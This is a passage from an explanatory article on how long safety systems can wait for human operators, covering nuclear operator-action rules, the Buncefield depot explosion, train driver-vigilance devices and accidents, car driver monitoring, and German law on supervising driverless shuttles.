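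Reactor designers also need to know how soon they can count on an operator. In the United States, many of them followed a "ten-minute rule", under which safety could not depend on any operator action in the first ten minutes. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found no written statement of the rule or basis for it. An attempt to turn the rule into a standard began in 1973. The next year, the Atomic Energy Commission objected that the margins should be much longer, for example one hour. A 1976 draft set 10 minutes for the milder, more frequent accidents and 20 for the more severe, rarer ones. The drafters acknowledged that the available data could not justify these values. They later suggested keeping the draft's framework but waiting to set the values until research had provided some data to base them on.

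The draft became the American Nuclear Society standard ANS-58.8. It divides response time into the time until the first indication, the time for diagnosis, and the time to operate the controls, with at least one minute for each separate manipulation. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (American Nuclear Society, 2019; reaffirmed 2024), covers how to calculate and validate the time for each action. Ten minutes is not a uniform minimum in practice. An industry paper with regulators' comments, published by the NRC (2008), lists several actions that plant licenses credit in less than 15 minutes, and one in which operators may have less than 10.

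The same paper proposed that operators who see two separate alarms need almost no time for diagnosis. The NRC staff replied that this seemed unrealistic, because an accident combined with a control-system failure would set off a cascade of alarms. The 737 MAX pilots faced a similar confusion of simultaneous alerts.

### The 30-minute rule

European regulators use a longer period. Their association, WENRA, expects that existing reactors will need no operator action to start safety systems during the first 30 minutes after the initiating event, unless the licensee can justify an exception. The British regulator, ONR, applies a similar principle but counts from when the control room receives an indication, according to its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). If a fault takes five minutes to show up, the British period ends five minutes later than WENRA's.

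German reactor rules also define when a person may act in place of an automatic trip. KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), from the country's nuclear standards commission, defines a class of alarm after which staff must start a protective action within a specified period.

The thirty-minute figure is meant to make designers build automatic systems large enough to protect the plant without operator help during the period when people are most likely to make mistakes. ONR states that the figure is not based on a systematic analysis of response times, since any figure derived that way would depend on the event and the plant.

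Suppose manual cooling must begin within 45 minutes of the first indication, and detection, diagnosis and planning take 30 minutes. An operator who then needs 5 minutes at the control panel finishes with 10 minutes to spare. If someone must instead walk 10 minutes to a valve and spend 8 minutes opening it, the action finishes at 48 minutes, which is too late. The designer must then automate the valve, enlarge the automatic cooling system so that it lasts longer, or move the control. If analysis shows that diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the calculation must use that figure.

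A reactor shuts down before its operators have to respond, whereas a car under UN Regulation 157 stops only after its driver has had time to take over. Shutting down first works because automatic cooling can keep the reactor safe for half an hour while the operators think.

Operators may still act during the 30 minutes. ONR expects the design to let them start a safety system early or restore one that has failed, but to prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly. It also accepts shorter times for some simple tasks, such as stopping a crane when an alarm sounds, because the driver is already at the controls and stopping is always the right response.

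### False trips

A trip that never waits for a person will sometimes shut down a healthy plant. The owner loses production and the staff must restart it, which usually involves more manual work and less familiar conditions than steady running. Staff may also be tempted to bypass a trip that keeps acting for no reason. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* notes that a bypass is sometimes necessary, but a bypassed trip offers no protection until somebody restores it.

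False activation can also create a hazard. If emergency cooling starts by mistake while a reactor is at full power, it can overfill the vessel that regulates the coolant's pressure. Water then escapes through a safety valve, which can stick open and cause the kind of leak that emergency cooling is meant to handle. This is the case in the NRC document where operators may have less than ten minutes. KTA therefore separates protective actions that can never block another when triggered by mistake, such as a rapid reactor shutdown, from those that can.

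Designers can reduce both false and missed trips by installing several sensors and letting them vote. In a two-out-of-three system, the plant trips when at least two of three sensors report a dangerous reading. If each sensor independently has a probability p of being dead when needed, the system misses the danger when two or three of them are dead:

probability of a missed trip = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

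The same formula gives the probability of a false trip if p stands for the chance that a sensor wrongly reports danger. Take a 1% chance that a sensor is dead and a 2% chance that it gives a false signal in a given month, with the signal lasting until a check at the end of the month:

| Arrangement | Missed trip when needed | False trip in a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two sensors trips the plant | 0.01% | 3.96% |
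| Both of two sensors must agree | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Two out of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Compared with a single sensor, a pair can reduce either missed dangers or false trips, but it roughly doubles the other. Using three sensors and requiring two to agree reduces both. Compared with a pair in which either sensor can trip the plant, this two-out-of-three voting misses three times as many real dangers but causes about 33 times fewer false trips. It also lets staff repair a faulty sensor before it causes a shutdown.

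These figures depend on the sensors failing independently. KTA lists a faulty production batch, flooding and fire among the causes that can disable several components at once. If one failed sensor in ten has a cause that disables all three, the chance of a missed trip rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Extra sensors also give no protection if the trip relies on a single valve and that valve sticks.

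### Buncefield

In December 2005 a tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, after its gauge and its automatic cut-off had both failed and the staff had not noticed. The official account of the causes is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, from the regulators responsible for major industrial hazards:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 18:50, December 10 | A pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to Tank 912 |
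| 03:05, December 11 | The level on the control-room display stopped rising, although the tank was still filling |
| 05:37 | Petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and the high-level switch had not tripped |
| Soon afterward | Cameras recorded a white vapor around the tank, which spread to a diameter of about 360 m |
| 06:01 | Somebody pressed the fire alarm, and the vapor exploded almost immediately |

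Tank 912 overflowed two hours and 32 minutes after its gauge failed. That would have been ample time for a person to respond, but all three control-room alarms used the reading from the same gauge. The reading had frozen below their thresholds, so no alarm alerted the supervisors, who normally relied on the alarms to control filling. The screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

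The gauge had stuck 14 times since August 31. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor. Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, writes that the contractor's visit reports mentioned stiff gears and bearings that needed replacing, but nobody replaced the bearings. The supervisors knew the system was unreliable. One had asked for a backup high-level switch, and supervisors sometimes used a small alarm clock as a reminder that a tank was nearly full.

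They also had little control over the pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, its flow rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without their knowledge. In the worked example, the same rise would cut the process safety time from about 16 minutes to 10. The red emergency stop button on their screen had never been connected, so they could stop the flow only by telephoning another terminal or using a manual call point on the neighboring site. Staff believed that the depot's operator could face a financial penalty if they slowed or stopped deliveries from this pipeline.

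The automatic cut-off was supposed to work without any of this. Its switch had a test lever, which a technician raised to simulate a full tank. Afterward the lever had to return to horizontal, where a padlock held it. If it dropped lower, the switch could no longer detect a high level. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and left it off. A technician could therefore test the switch successfully and leave it disabled. Two-out-of-three voting would not have helped if the same installers had left the padlocks off all three switches.

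Later versions of the gauging software could sound an alarm when a tank's level reading stayed still while petrol was flowing in. This fairly simple change might have alerted the supervisors at about 3 a.m. Instead, tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the vapor and told staff. Pressing the fire alarm also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapor cloud.

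More than 250,000 liters of petrol had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighboring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion. Courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

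Like an earlier inquiry into the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, the COMAH Competent Authority concluded that protection systems should not rely on operators responding to alarms and that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring. The switch's manufacturer has since added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

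## Checking that the operator is still there

A driver who collapses or falls asleep doesn't ask for help, and the train keeps going. Railways therefore check for an able driver throughout the journey, using three kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | What the driver must do | When it applies the brakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead-man's switch | Keep constant pressure on a pedal or handle | Within seconds of the pressure stopping |
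| Vigilance device (in the United States, an "alerter") | Press a button or move a control every so often | When the driver doesn't respond to a warning |
| Automatic train protection | Keep the train below a calculated speed | When the train goes too fast, whatever state the driver is in |

A dead-man's switch and a vigilance device monitor the driver, while automatic train protection monitors the train. In four well-documented accidents, the cab had no automatic protection that would have stopped the train in time, and the checks on the driver failed or were missing.

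### Dead-man's switches

A dead-man's switch works only if a driver who loses consciousness lets go of it. On February 8, 1986, a Canadian National freight train passed a red signal near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. The freight train was over its 50 mph limit at the preceding caution signal and never slowed down, according to the railway blog Traingeek (2011). The freight train's lead locomotive had a dead-man's pedal but no vigilance device.

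Many drivers found the pedal tiresome and weighed it down, often with a worn-out brake shoe, according to UrbanToronto's *Hinton train collision*. Nobody could establish whether this crew had done so, because the collision destroyed the locomotive. According to a summary by the regional news site paNOW, the official inquiry, Foisy's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (1986), attributed the crew's failure to stop to incapacitation or other unknown factors.

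On January 31, 2003, a passenger train accelerated at full power out of Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's safety investigation, *Waterfall*, found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart condition. The weight of the driver's legs probably kept the deadman pedal pressed.

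The driver could keep the train running with either a twist grip or a foot pedal. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, and too much or too little pressure cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. In 1988, the year these trains entered service, an instructor reported that the weight of his legs was enough to hold the pedal there. The manufacturer could not reproduce this at first, but in 1991 it wrote that this was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg, and the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg.

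Investigators tested the idea with three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight, first in a simulator and then on a moving train. A person weighing over 110 kg who sat limp with both feet forward on the pedal held it in position without trying. The pedal also took less force to hold than to engage. On the accident train and five others, it took 84 to 96 newtons to engage, but it did not release until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

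Some drivers defeated the pedal by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 other carriages they sampled, although maintenance staff may have made some of them.

The dead-man's system passed its tests after the crash. The routine inspection, pressing the pedal until a light came on, could not reveal that an unconscious driver might keep it pressed. The railway's other safeguard was the guard, who had an emergency brake in his own compartment. He realized something was wrong only when the train failed to slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. Nobody had trained him to recognize a speeding train, and some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver.

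The same weakness reappeared in south London on November 9, 2016, when a tram overturned on a curve near Sandilands, killing seven people and seriously injuring 19. The driver had to keep pressing the control lever down. If he let go, an alarm would sound for 4 seconds before the tram braked. *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, found that this safety device worked. The driver had evidently kept pressing the lever after losing awareness of his task, possibly during a microsleep, an involuntary sleep lasting a few seconds.

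RAIB notes that the weight of an arm can be enough to hold the lever. The maintenance instruction introduced after the accident specifies a holding force of 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, about the weight of 0.6 to 0.9 kg. An adult's arm weighs several times that. In a later incident in Manchester, RAIB (2020) found that a driver's safety device had again failed to detect a temporary loss of awareness. The tram passed a stop signal, and the driver of a second tram stopped in time to avoid a collision.

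A stiffer lever or pedal would be harder for a limp body to hold. But it would also tire healthy drivers, who might then wedge it in place with a brake shoe or a flagstick.

### How often an alerter checks

A vigilance device avoids part of this problem because it requires repeated responses, which a resting arm or a brake shoe cannot provide. A typical device waits, shows a light, sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Modern versions are often "task-linked", meaning that ordinary driving actions also restart the timer, so a busy driver seldom sees the light.

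US regulations set the waiting time for locomotive alerters in section 229.140 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The same formula appears in the copy published by FindLaw, a legal website:

interval in seconds = 2400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

A train traveling at S miles per hour covers S/3600 of a mile each second, so in 2400/S seconds it covers 2400/3600 of a mile. The alarm therefore sounds after two thirds of a mile (about 1.07 km) without a response, whatever the train's speed.

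| Speed | Interval before the alarm | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 mph | 30 s | 0.67 miles |
| 60 mph | 40 s | 0.67 miles |
| 30 mph | 80 s | 0.67 miles |
| 10 mph | 110–130 s | 0.31–0.36 miles |

The rule allows a deviation of 10 seconds either way, so an alerter set for 60 mph may sound after 30 to 50 seconds. Below 20 mph, a fixed range of 110 to 130 seconds replaces the formula. On locomotives that entered service on or after June 10, 2013, a light must also come on at least 5 seconds before the alarm.

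Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* gives federal inspectors guidance on requiring a manual reset of the alerter's timer. Without that requirement, other equipment in the cab could keep resetting it while the driver slept.

On December 1, 2013, a Metro-North commuter train took a curve with a 30 mph limit at 82 mph near Spuyten Duyvil station in New York. It derailed, and four people died. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailment of Metro-North Passenger Train 8808*, the driving cab had no alerter and did not have to have one. The event recorder shows how long the driver did nothing:

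| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7:14:37 | The driver moved the throttle to its highest position, his last recorded action |
| 7:15:41 | The train reached 70 mph, the limit for the line |
| 7:16:45 | It entered the 30 mph section at 79 mph |
| 7:16:56 | The recording ended as the train derailed |

At 70 mph, the formula gives an interval of 34 seconds. An alerter would have sounded at about 7:15:11, more than a minute and a half before the train reached the 30 mph section. The driver later said he felt "dazed and hypnotized" until the train's motion roused him, so an alarm might well have roused him sooner.

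The two federal agencies that investigated the derailment disagreed about fatigue. The Federal Railroad Administration considered it improbable, based on software that estimates it from hours of work and rest. NTSB's *Metro-North Railroad Derailment* concluded that the driver had fallen asleep because of severe undiagnosed sleep apnea, made worse by a recent change from late to early shifts. The NTSB's explanation is more convincing because the software cannot account for a medical condition.

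An alerter might have sounded too late at Sandilands. Before the curve, the tram ran through tunnels at about 80 km/h (50 mph), and the driver had almost nothing to do for about 49 seconds. RAIB found that this was the longest such stretch on the tramway. The US formula does not apply to British trams, but at 50 mph it gives an interval of 48 seconds. A timer reset by the driver's last action would have sounded about when he needed to brake, and the warning itself would have used up more time.

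The NSW Ministry of Transport draws a similar conclusion from the Waterfall crash. A study for the official inquiry found that a vigilance device like the one on another Sydney fleet would have stopped the train from overturning. The train passed a signal before the crash about 68 seconds after the driver's last probable action. But on other stretches of track, a train could reach a dangerous speed within the shortest vigilance cycle, so the investigators did not consider such a device a completely reliable backup.

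### The braking curve

Automatic train protection avoids the problem of timing by calculating when the train itself must begin to slow. For a curve with a speed limit, the calculation works backward from the start of the curve:

1. The equipment needs the speed limit v₀ and the distance d to the place where it begins.
2. It assumes a braking rate a that the train can reliably achieve.
3. It calculates the highest speed from which the train could still slow to the limit in time: v = √(v₀² + 2ad).
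4. It moves the braking point back by the distance the train covers before the brakes take hold, and usually moves a warning to the driver back further still.
5. It compares the train's actual speed with the result throughout the approach, and brakes if the train is too fast.

Plotting the highest safe speed against distance gives the braking curve. For a 30 mph limit and an assumed braking rate of 1 m/s², it contains these points:

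| Distance before the limit | Highest speed if the brakes act at once |
| --- | --- |
| 400 m | 70 mph |
| 300 m | 62 mph |
| 200 m | 54 mph |
| 100 m | 44 mph |
| 0 m | 30 mph |

If the brakes take 3 seconds to act, a train at 70 mph covers another 94 m before it starts to slow, so the equipment must command braking 494 m before the limit. To give the driver a 5-second warning, it must sound the alarm 650 m before the limit.

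The equipment must intervene by the last point on the track where braking at the full assumed rate would still slow the train enough for the curve. The driver's time budget ends at that point. Until then the driver can brake normally, and the equipment doesn't need to check whether the driver is awake.

At Sandilands, that point lay inside the tunnel. The tram came out at 78 km/h, less than 100 m before a curve with a 20 km/h limit. To slow to the limit within 100 m, it would have had to brake at 2.2 m/s² from the moment it emerged. The driver braked, but the tram was still doing 73 km/h as it entered the curve. RAIB calculated that it would overturn at anything above 49 km/h. British trams had no automatic speed enforcement, and the sign showing the lower limit stood at the curve, so a driver who relied on it would brake too late.

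The NTSB listed the absence of positive train control, the American form of this protection, as a contributing cause at Spuyten Duyvil. Eight days after the derailment, Metro-North changed its signal system to enforce the 30 mph limit there. It made similar changes at five other curves and five movable bridges, and began installing alerters in the cabs that lacked them.

In Britain, the chief inspector of RAIB (2017) called for technology that would intervene when a tram approaches a hazard too fast or when its driver loses awareness. The safety regulator ORR reports that every tram network has since fitted equipment for both purposes or set out a dated plan to do so.

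Speed enforcement covers only the hazards in its data. It can slow a tram for a curve, but it does not detect a pedestrian who steps onto the track, so somebody still has to watch the line.

### Cars that check their drivers

Level 2 cars check their drivers more often than locomotives do. UN Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the driver's eyes are directed at something relevant to driving. The instrument panel doesn't count. Under UNECE's schedule, a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h and never looks back gets these warnings:

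| Latest time after looking away | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| 5 s | Tells the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Makes the warning more intense, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tells the driver to take over steering, or both steering and speed, immediately |
| 18 s | Begins the driver unavailability response, which brings the car to a safe stop |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 650 m in those 18 seconds. A driver who keeps watching the road but lets go of the wheel gets longer, up to about 30 seconds. The manufacturer may shorten the sequence or skip stages.

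The unavailability response uses a "risk mitigation function" defined in another UN rule, Regulation 79. If the car can propose or initiate lane changes, the function must also be able to move the car toward a slower or emergency lane on a motorway where this is safe. After more than one such response, the system must stay unavailable until the next engine start.

These checks are stricter than the availability test in Level 3 cars because a Level 2 driver is supposed to supervise at all times. Even so, the regulation lets a 0.2-second glance at the road count as renewed attention if that is long enough for the situation. Manufacturers must have a way to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

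### Aircraft that land themselves

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, chooses a runway, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot appears unresponsive. A pilot who recovers can switch it off and take over.

Its first reported use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed near Denver after losing cabin pressure. The system broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, but the aircraft's operator said both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and chose to leave the system on. The error did little harm because landing soon was also the right choice for conscious pilots.

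### What a response proves

A vigilance device's button proves that somebody pressed it, but a press is much weaker evidence that the driver knows where the train is or what the next signal shows.

A drowsy driver might press the button by reflex. The Sandilands driver kept his lever down after he had lost awareness, which shows that a practiced action can continue after attention lapses. This is only indirect evidence, since holding a lever is easier than answering an alarm. The other three accidents provide no evidence either way because the leading cabs had no vigilance device. If the Spuyten Duyvil driver had been answering an alerter by reflex, he would have needed three presses to reach the 30 mph section.

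Some invented numbers show why a missing response says more than a press does. Suppose that a driver is drowsy at 100 of 10,000 checks, and answers 90% of the checks when drowsy and 99.9% when alert:

| | Driver drowsy | Driver alert | Share drowsy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presses the button | 90 | 9,890 | 0.9% |
| Doesn't press it | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Before the check, the chance that the driver was drowsy was 1%. If the driver presses the alerter button, that chance falls only to 0.9%, but if the driver misses the press, it rises to 50%. A missed press is therefore a good reason to stop the train, while a press adds little evidence that the driver is alert.

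Cameras have a similar limit. According to the introduction to Regulation 171, driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving.

Task-linked devices can count an action that is part of the problem as a sign of alertness, although they seem like an improvement because they monitor real driving actions. The last action the drivers at Waterfall and Spuyten Duyvil are known or thought to have taken was applying full power, which a task-linked device would have counted as a sign of alertness.

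## Driverless vehicles under German law

When a driverless shuttle meets something it can't handle, the only person able to help may be in a control room across town. Germany has allowed such vehicles since 2021, on condition that they can stop safely without help. The law calls the person in the control room the "technical supervision", shortened here to "supervisor".

The 2021 amendment added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, it aimed to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular service. The government had shuttle buses and goods transport in mind (Library of Congress, 2021). The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022) contains the details. Each vehicle needs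 an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) and may drive itself only in an area that the responsible authority has approved.

### A blocked road

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the shuttle's lane, and the shuttle could get past only by crossing a solid white line. The table shows what happens next. "Act" means the Road Traffic Act. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), includes the Act's technical requirements.

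| Step | Provision |
| --- | --- |
| The shuttle finds that it can't continue without breaking a traffic rule. It stops in the safest place possible and turns on its hazard lamps. | Act, 1e(2) no. 3 and 1d(4) |
| It proposes maneuvers to the supervisor and sends data for judging the situation. | Act, 1e(2) no. 4 |
| The supervisor assesses a proposal and approves it if it would not endanger traffic. | Act, 1d(3) and 1f(2) no. 1 |
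| Alternatively, the supervisor deactivates the driving function, and the shuttle stays in the minimal-risk condition. | Act, 1d(3) and 1e(2) no. 8 |
| The shuttle checks the maneuver it has received. If the maneuver would endanger people, it refuses and remains stopped. | Act, 1e(2) no. 5 |
| Otherwise it carries out the maneuver by itself. | AFGBV, Annex 1 no. 14.1 |

Only the shuttle's own functions steer it while it drives itself, as the Bundesregierung's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* explains. The supervisor does not steer it from the control room. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no driver" and "no remote driving" among its principles, along with a supervisor whose role fits the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Since 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed a person to drive a vehicle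 remotely. That person's reaction time matters much as an onboard driver's does, and any delay in the radio link adds to it.

Either the supervisor or the shuttle can therefore block a maneuver. Even if the supervisor approves crossing the line, the shuttle can still stay put if it detects an oncoming cyclist. But it can only respond to what it detects. The Cruise car in San Francisco had not detected that a woman was underneath it, so a check of this kind would probably have let it move. A supervisor might have noticed her on the video if the car had been required to wait for approval.

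Before ending the minimal-risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result (AFGBV, section 14(3)). This makes a hasty approval less likely but takes time at every stop. If one supervisor handles ten shuttles that each stop twice an hour, and each stop takes two minutes to handle, the supervisor has 40 minutes of work per hour. If a power cut triples the number of stops, the work rises to 120 minutes per hour, more than one person can do, and the queue grows for as long as the outage lasts.

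### Why the answer has no deadline

In a Level 3 car, the takeover request comes while the car is moving, so the lead time must cover both the time budget and the fallback (L ≥ B + F). At the blocked road, the shuttle completes its fallback first and is stationary while it waits for the supervisor's answer. The lead time therefore only has to cover the fallback (L ≥ F), however long the supervisor takes to answer.

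| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person who answers | A driver in the vehicle | A supervisor, who can be elsewhere |
| Vehicle while it waits | Normally still driving | Stopped with its hazard lamps on |
| What the person must do | Take over the driving without delay (Act, 1b) | Assess and approve a maneuver, or deactivate the vehicle (Act, 1f(2)) |
| If nobody answers | The car begins to stop | The vehicle stays where it is |

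If no human responds in time, a Level 4 vehicle stops and stays stopped. The Act sets no time after which it may proceed without approval. The ordinance is stricter for a vehicle without conventional driving controls, which can leave the minimal-risk condition only if the supervisor initiates it (Annex 1 no. 2).

The shuttle must also put itself in the minimal-risk condition when it reaches a limit of its system, develops a fault that affects its driving or arrives at the edge of its operating area (Act, 1e(2) no. 7). This arrangement depends on the vehicle recognizing its limits in time, rather than on a person reacting quickly.

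The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung*, a committee recommendation on the 2021 bill, supplied the wording about stopping in "the safest possible place" for the definition of the minimal-risk condition. This wording rules out stopping in a worse place when a better one is available, but on a narrow street the safest possible place may still be the traffic lane.

### Where time still matters

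When the shuttle needs an approval or a deactivation, it must alert the supervisor with enough time in reserve (Act, 1e(2) no. 9). The Act does not specify how many seconds that is. An early alert can shorten the stop. If a shuttle traveling at 30 km/h identifies a closed road 500 m ahead, it can alert the supervisor about a minute before it arrives. If the supervisor needs 90 seconds to understand the situation, the shuttle waits for about 30 seconds.

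The shuttle must also put itself in the minimal-risk condition if the radio link to the supervisor breaks or somebody gains unauthorized access to it (Act, 1e(2) no. 10). The industry association Bitkom objected to this in its response to the drafts, *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren & Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2021). The objection has some merit for short interruptions, since a working shuttle that loses its signal for two seconds can still drive. But nobody can deactivate the shuttle remotely or help it past an obstacle while the link is down, so a longer loss is a good reason to stop, preferably somewhere with a signal.

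The ordinance is meant to prevent such stops by restricting which roads the vehicles may use. The keeper, the person or company running the vehicle, must show that a supervisor can deactivate it and approve maneuvers at any time throughout the operating area (section 8(1)). If this is no longer assured, the authority must withdraw its approval of the area (section 10(1)). However, when authorities judge whether an area is suitable, they disregard unforeseeable circumstances such as force majeure (section 9(2)). They could therefore leave out an event like the San Francisco power cut, even though many vehicles need help at once during such an event.

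In regular operation, a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers may not normally accelerate at more than 2.4 m/s² on level ground, and the ordinance's collision tests assume that it brakes at the same rate. At that rate, a stop from 30 km/h takes 14 m, compared with 6 m at the 6 m/s² assumed for other vehicles. Once the shuttle is in the minimal-risk condition, the supervisor must contact the people on board immediately (Act, 1f(2) no. 4). A passenger having a heart attack, for example, needs a quick answer even if the shuttle has stopped safely. Passengers can also deactivate the vehicle themselves, and it then brings itself to a stop.

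The longer the shuttle blocks the road, the more it harms other traffic, as the 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco showed. How quickly it can leave depends on what stopped it. If the road was blocked, an approved maneuver may be enough. If the vehicle has a defect, the supervisor must drive it manually until there is a lasting repair (section 14(3)), or have a trained helper do so (section 14(2)). The ordinance allows manual driving by remote control only at walking pace and from no more than 6 m away, and anything faster requires a driver's seat (Annex 1 no. 4). A person therefore has to go to the shuttle. From a depot 10 km away, at an average of 30 km/h, the trip takes 20 minutes.

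When a defect forces the shuttle into the minimal-risk condition, it must use an emergency mode with hazard lamps and, after any initial braking, drive only at walking pace (Annex 1 no. 3), which limits its ability to get out of the way by itself. At 6 km/h, it needs a minute to reach a parking bay 100 m ahead.

If the stopped vehicle endangers the safety and flow of traffic, section 14(3) requires its immediate removal from the road. The supervisor can investigate afterward, using the stored driving data. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls for a practicable interpretation in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. The duty is already limited, because it applies only when the vehicle endangers traffic, and "immediately" (*unverzüglich*) in German law means without culpable delay, not within a fixed number of minutes. When a conventional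 car breaks down, its driver is usually there to help push it aside, which is a reason to ask more of the keeper of an empty one.

### The supervisor's job

A Level 4 vehicle must manage its driving task without constant monitoring (Act, 1e(2) no. 1), and should need the supervisor only in exceptional situations (AFGBV, Annex 1 no. 14). The supervisor's work therefore consists mainly of responding to the vehicle. Section 1f(2) of the Act gives the supervisor four duties:

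- to assess proposed maneuvers and approve the acceptable ones
- to deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- to evaluate the vehicle's reports on its own condition and take any measures needed to protect traffic
- to contact the occupants immediately and protect traffic when the vehicle enters the minimal-risk condition

The supervisor must be a natural person with a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. He or she also needs training from the vehicle's manufacturer and a driving license for that class of vehicle. Anyone with more than three penalty points in the driving register does not count as reliable enough (AFGBV, section 14(1)).

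Bitkom's *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022) argued that the high formal qualifications required by the draft would make hiring harder without improving safety. The association wanted supervisors of large fleets to be able to share the work with people trained for particular tasks. The adopted ordinance partly allows this. With the keeper's consent, a supervisor may use helpers, who need at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade but no engineering degree. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, with a practical test at the end that includes simulated breakdowns. Helpers with the right driving license may approve maneuvers (section 14(2)).

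That seems a better test for the job than a degree, because approving a maneuver around a fallen tree takes judgment about traffic more than knowledge of engineering. However, Section 14 sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, and that number affects the length of a queue more than a supervisor's degree does.

The keeper must also have someone check the vehicle every day, starting with a test drive, and carry out an overall inspection every 90 days (section 13). Bitkom argues that automated self-diagnosis makes the physical test drive unnecessary. Self-diagnosis can find many faults sooner than a daily drive, but it can miss a fault in the diagnostic equipment itself. The alarms at Buncefield had a similar weakness, because they all relied on the gauge that had stuck.

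### Who pays when something goes wrong

The keeper is liable for injuries and damage from the vehicle's operation, even if no one was at fault. The only general exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a technical defect. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Act doubles the usual maximum liability for harm caused by automated driving, to €10 million for personal injury. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer and don't have to show what went wrong in the software.

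After a crash in a Level 3 car, German law presumes that the driver was at fault, and the driver must prove otherwise. No such presumption applies to the supervisor of a driverless vehicle, so the claimant must prove that the supervisor negligently breached a duty. This fits the division of work, since the driverless vehicle is supposed to be safe while it waits for the supervisor.

The dispute is harder when the insurer has paid and tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer must prove a specific defect or breach of duty, often with limited access to the vehicle's data. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a new product liability directive that expressly treats software as a product and can ease the burden of proof for injured people in technically complex cases.

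### British and European rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates journeys with a "user-in-charge" from those without one. A user-in-charge may have to take over within a set period after a transition demand, and the vehicle must be able to respond safely if they don't. Without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey. Germany relies on a qualified individual for this role, while the British operator can be a company. Under both laws, constant supervision is not a substitute for a capable vehicle. The British definition of autonomous travel excludes a vehicle that someone is monitoring in order to intervene immediately.

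EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets technical requirements for Level 4 systems and allows EU-wide approval. The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within the area it is designed for but, unlike German law, does not require separate approval of the operating area. Vehicles that also have a driver's seat may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so no driver has to take over a moving vehicle.

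Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. A valet-parking system must go directly to the minimal-risk condition when it detects damage or misuse. But if the car only appears to have left its permitted area because of a temporary positioning error, it may continue once it confirms that it is still inside. A similar tolerance for brief radio dropouts would answer much of Bitkom's objection to the German rule.

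### Approvals and operation so far

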